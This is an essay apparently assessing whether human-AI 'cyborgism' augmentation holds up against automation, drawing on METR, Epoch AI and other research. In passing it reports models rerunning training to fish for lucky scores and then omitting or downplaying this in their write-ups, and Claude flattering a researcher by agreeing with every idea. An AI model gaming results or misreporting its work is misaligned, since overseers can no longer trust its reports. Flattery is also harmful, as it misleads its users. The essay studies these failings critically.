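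The proposal treats a base model as having no character of its own, and a researcher can delete a conversation that has gone wrong without hesitation. Claude 3 Sonnet, however, was an assistant model with a voice that its users recognised from one conversation to the next and missed when it was gone. Someone can hold both views by treating the simulator as a tool and caring about one of the characters it can produce. The views conflict when a character has opinions about the work, because someone who cares about the character may be less willing to ignore its opinions.

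Taking part in the funeral shows that janus had become interested in the character of particular models and in what companies do with them. It doesn't establish that janus has abandoned Cyborgism or thinks models can suffer. deepfates has made no known comment on how janus's interests have changed. deepfates's own account of the funeral is playful, with the hosts raising the model from the dead "through collective belief", but they also responded to the loss practically by building Claude Lives with Anima Labs. *Member of Technical Staff* describes Claude Lives as the only remaining way to talk to Claude 3 Sonnet.

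## Whether augmentation has held up as an alternative to automation

In 2023 Kees and janus had little evidence for their proposal beyond janus's testimony. Researchers have since tested both people working with AI and AI working alone. For augmentation to compete with automation, a person and a model have to achieve more together than either would alone, and the gain has to justify the person's time. For Kees and janus's proposal to succeed, alignment research also has to benefit.

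### Whether a person and a model do better together

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

$$g \approx \frac{\text{score together} - \text{score of whichever did better alone}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}.$$

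Combinations of people and AI usually beat people working alone, but on average they did somewhat worse than the better of the two alone (−0.23). Combining them tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. A plausible reason is that people who can't tell when the AI is right will overrule some of its good answers and accept some of its bad ones.

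The human-AI combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions. Loom involves both, because the model writes the text and the person chooses between versions. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI is now better than people at many more tasks, so people probably add something less often.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested 16 developers at their real work. The developers listed 246 tasks from large projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer when they could use it.

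The developers could ignore the AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help. Being allowed to use a tool shouldn't slow down someone who knows when to use it, so the slowdown suggests that these developers often didn't know. This is a problem for a proposal that relies on the person's feel for the model. Kees and janus could reply that the developers weren't trained cyborgs. They mostly used assistant models in the code editor Cursor, which fewer than half of them had tried before. But they typically had tens to hundreds of hours of experience with language models, which is more than most researchers would have when they started using a loom.

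METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first study took 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the newcomers took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks the real speedup is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they withheld some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

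TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So the developers may have had some idea of where AI would help. It is less clear that they were using it for augmentation, since some of them set an agent to work and did something unrelated while they waited, which is closer to delegating.

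### What it costs to keep a person in charge

Even if a person and a model do good work together, they may do it too slowly. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (ukc10014, 2023), an introduction that Kees co-wrote, warns that cyborgism might have a high "alignment tax", meaning the performance people give up by choosing a safer system. A person with a non-agentic model could be much less productive than an agent, because the person becomes the bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, a faster model can speed up the work only so much, since its user doesn't read any faster.

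Agents can also work alone for much longer than they could in 2023. METR measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months, and a November 2026 update that added much longer tasks found some abilities still growing exponentially. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that such abilities are getting harder to measure.

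A simple calculation shows when this makes delegation worthwhile. It is only an illustration. Suppose a task would take a person $H$ hours alone and $H/s$ hours with a model they steer throughout. They could instead spend $w$ hours writing instructions for an agent and $c$ hours checking its work. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, and the person does the task themselves with the model whenever it fails, then delegating first saves time if

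$$w + c < p\,\frac{H}{s}.$$

If a model makes a person 25 percent faster ($s = 1.25$) and an agent succeeds half the time, delegating a one-hour task to the agent saves time only if instructions and checking take less than 24 minutes. For a 30-hour task, the limit is 12 hours. When a computer can check the answer, checking takes hardly any of the person's time, and steering every step takes far more. Augmentation is more likely to be the faster choice where agents usually fail, or where a person needs a long time to check their work.

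Open-ended research still seems to be like that. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and computing power for experiments. The original authors graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, as if reviewing for a leading conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They began with hypotheses much like the authors' own but abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers kept criticising the drafts, often for faults that the human experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

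These are failures of steering, which Kees and janus assign to the human. Someone who knew the field could have checked in after five hours and told the agent to go back to its better idea. The study didn't include such a person, so it shows where one might help but doesn't measure how much.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that also shows why checking can be slow. Two models each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The better one, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get better scores by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The researchers therefore had to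 check every result themselves. Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human method in their training data, and they still failed to match it.

Agents did better in an experiment with less demanding judges. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, let a coding agent choose its own question, run the study on a laptop and write the paper. All five runs produced a paper without any research input from people, and AI reviewers placed the papers at or near the standard of an academic workshop. That is weak evidence of quality, since one of the AI reviewers that Kirgis and colleagues used had recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the experts later rejected. The more interesting finding for augmentation came from earlier trial runs, in which the agent's questions shifted a great deal when Fujimura reworded the sentence or two that defined the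 field of study. A person may therefore be able to redirect a whole project with very little text. This takes much less effort than choosing every paragraph, but it leaves nearly all the later decisions to the agent.

The bottleneck has not stopped AI from speeding up research at Anthropic, which still employs human researchers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't examine much of the basis for these findings because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at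 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The estimate also combines what people do with better tools and what agents do alone, so it can't show which contributed more to the acceleration.

Lifland and colleagues now expect that sometime in 2027 a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human team without AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such forecasts are exaggerated. Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's measure give task lengths 33 times longer than those OpenAI's models handle reliably in the company's internal work, and 41 times longer in Google's case. If Lifland and colleagues are right, a company that kept people steering every step would give up most of its speed and need a strong safety reason to do so.

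Gwern's *Guardian Angels* suggests reducing the effort of steering with a personal model that learns its user's values and preferences to amplify the user rather than replace them. Such a model could make the routine choices and leave the hard ones to the person. But this saves effort by handing choices to a machine, which is the slide toward automation that worried Kees and janus.

### Whether it helps alignment in particular

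Kees and janus hoped that tools for exploring ideas in prose would favour alignment research, but the alignment researcher Abram Demski found nearly the opposite. In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), Demski reports that language models were useful for programming, because one could keep pointing out faults in the code until it worked. On the mathematical and philosophical side of alignment, Demski writes, "I just get garbage". Claude agreed with whatever Demski proposed and repeated it back, and its own arguments were usually wrong. If that is typical, giving every researcher the same model speeds up those making AI more powerful more than those trying to make it safe.

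Demski admits that this was an impression, not an experiment. Models tend to help beginners more than experts, so the difference might only show that Demski is a better safety researcher than programmer. A commenter also pointed out that many safety researchers spend much of their time on ordinary machine learning, where models do help. And Demski was mostly describing versions of Claude that are now very old. But some of the gap has lasted. According to Newsroom America, models in METR's November tests still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

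Demski's remedy is a form of augmentation. Engineers would work with safety researchers who have their own approach to the problem and build tools to meet their needs. A researcher might highlight a bad passage, choose or write a correction, and see how it would change the model before accepting it. Demski insists that the researchers have their own approach because a plan to "use AI to accelerate alignment" is empty if the only alignment work it accelerates is that same plan.

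*Pantheon Interface* (Kees and Vanhanen, 2024) describes a later tool from the cyborgism project, in which the user types a stream of short thoughts and AI characters called "daemons" comment on them. Each daemon reads what the user has written so far, lists many possible responses, and narrows them down to one. The comments are meant to help the user think of things they otherwise wouldn't. The user writes every line of the main text, which gives them far more control than someone picking branches in Loom.

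Pantheon also leaves out much of the 2023 plan. Kees and Vanhanen tried to make daemons out of base models, but the daemons collapsed into "chaotic nonsense" when given a real user's writing. Pantheon therefore mostly uses an assistant model, with a base model only to guess the user's next thought. They had no particular use in mind, though they mention journaling, brainstorming and thinking through personal problems. They released the code to everyone because they expected little harm from it. One early user complained that the daemons often discarded their best questions. Kees and Vanhanen don't report testing whether people thought better with Pantheon than without it.

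No known measured result in alignment has come from cyborg methods, while automation has produced at least one. Kirgis and colleagues list a 2026 experiment by Wen and others in which agents worked on "weak-to-strong" training, where a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Alignment researchers study this as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents reportedly did better than the human researchers in a limited comparison. The task covers only a small part of alignment, and it suits agents because a computer could calculate the score. Still, researchers could give people with looms the same task and score them the same way.

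Agents have done less well on alignment questions without a score. One of the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues used came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and others, and was about how far people can control the characters that language models adopt. The agent's paper failed, but one of its results interested the reviewers. Training a model narrowly on harmful answers can make it misbehave in many other ways, but the agent found that training it only on the style of such answers didn't have this effect.

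### Whether long use dulls judgement

Cyborgism depends on the judgement of the person steering the model, and some critics think that long conversations with models weaken it. One has claimed that everyone in the cyborgism scene who talks a lot about chatting with models seems to lose the ability to think critically. Someone replied that the critic might be remembering only the people who fit the theory, and was judging them by their social media posts. That is a good objection to "everyone", but it doesn't show that the habit is harmless. Another participant thought the claim was probably partly true, because conversations with models are often full of flattery and falsehoods. Demski's experience with an agreeable Claude illustrates how this could happen, since a researcher who is told that every idea is good gets little practice at finding the bad ones.

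In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. Reported critical thinking was lower among people with more confidence in the AI and higher among those with more confidence in themselves. This is consistent with the charge that AI weakens judgement, but the survey relied on self-reports and can't show whether it did or whether less critical people trusted AI more to begin with. Heavy users may not notice such a loss themselves. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by 39 percentage points, and speed is much easier to notice than a gradual loss of judgement.
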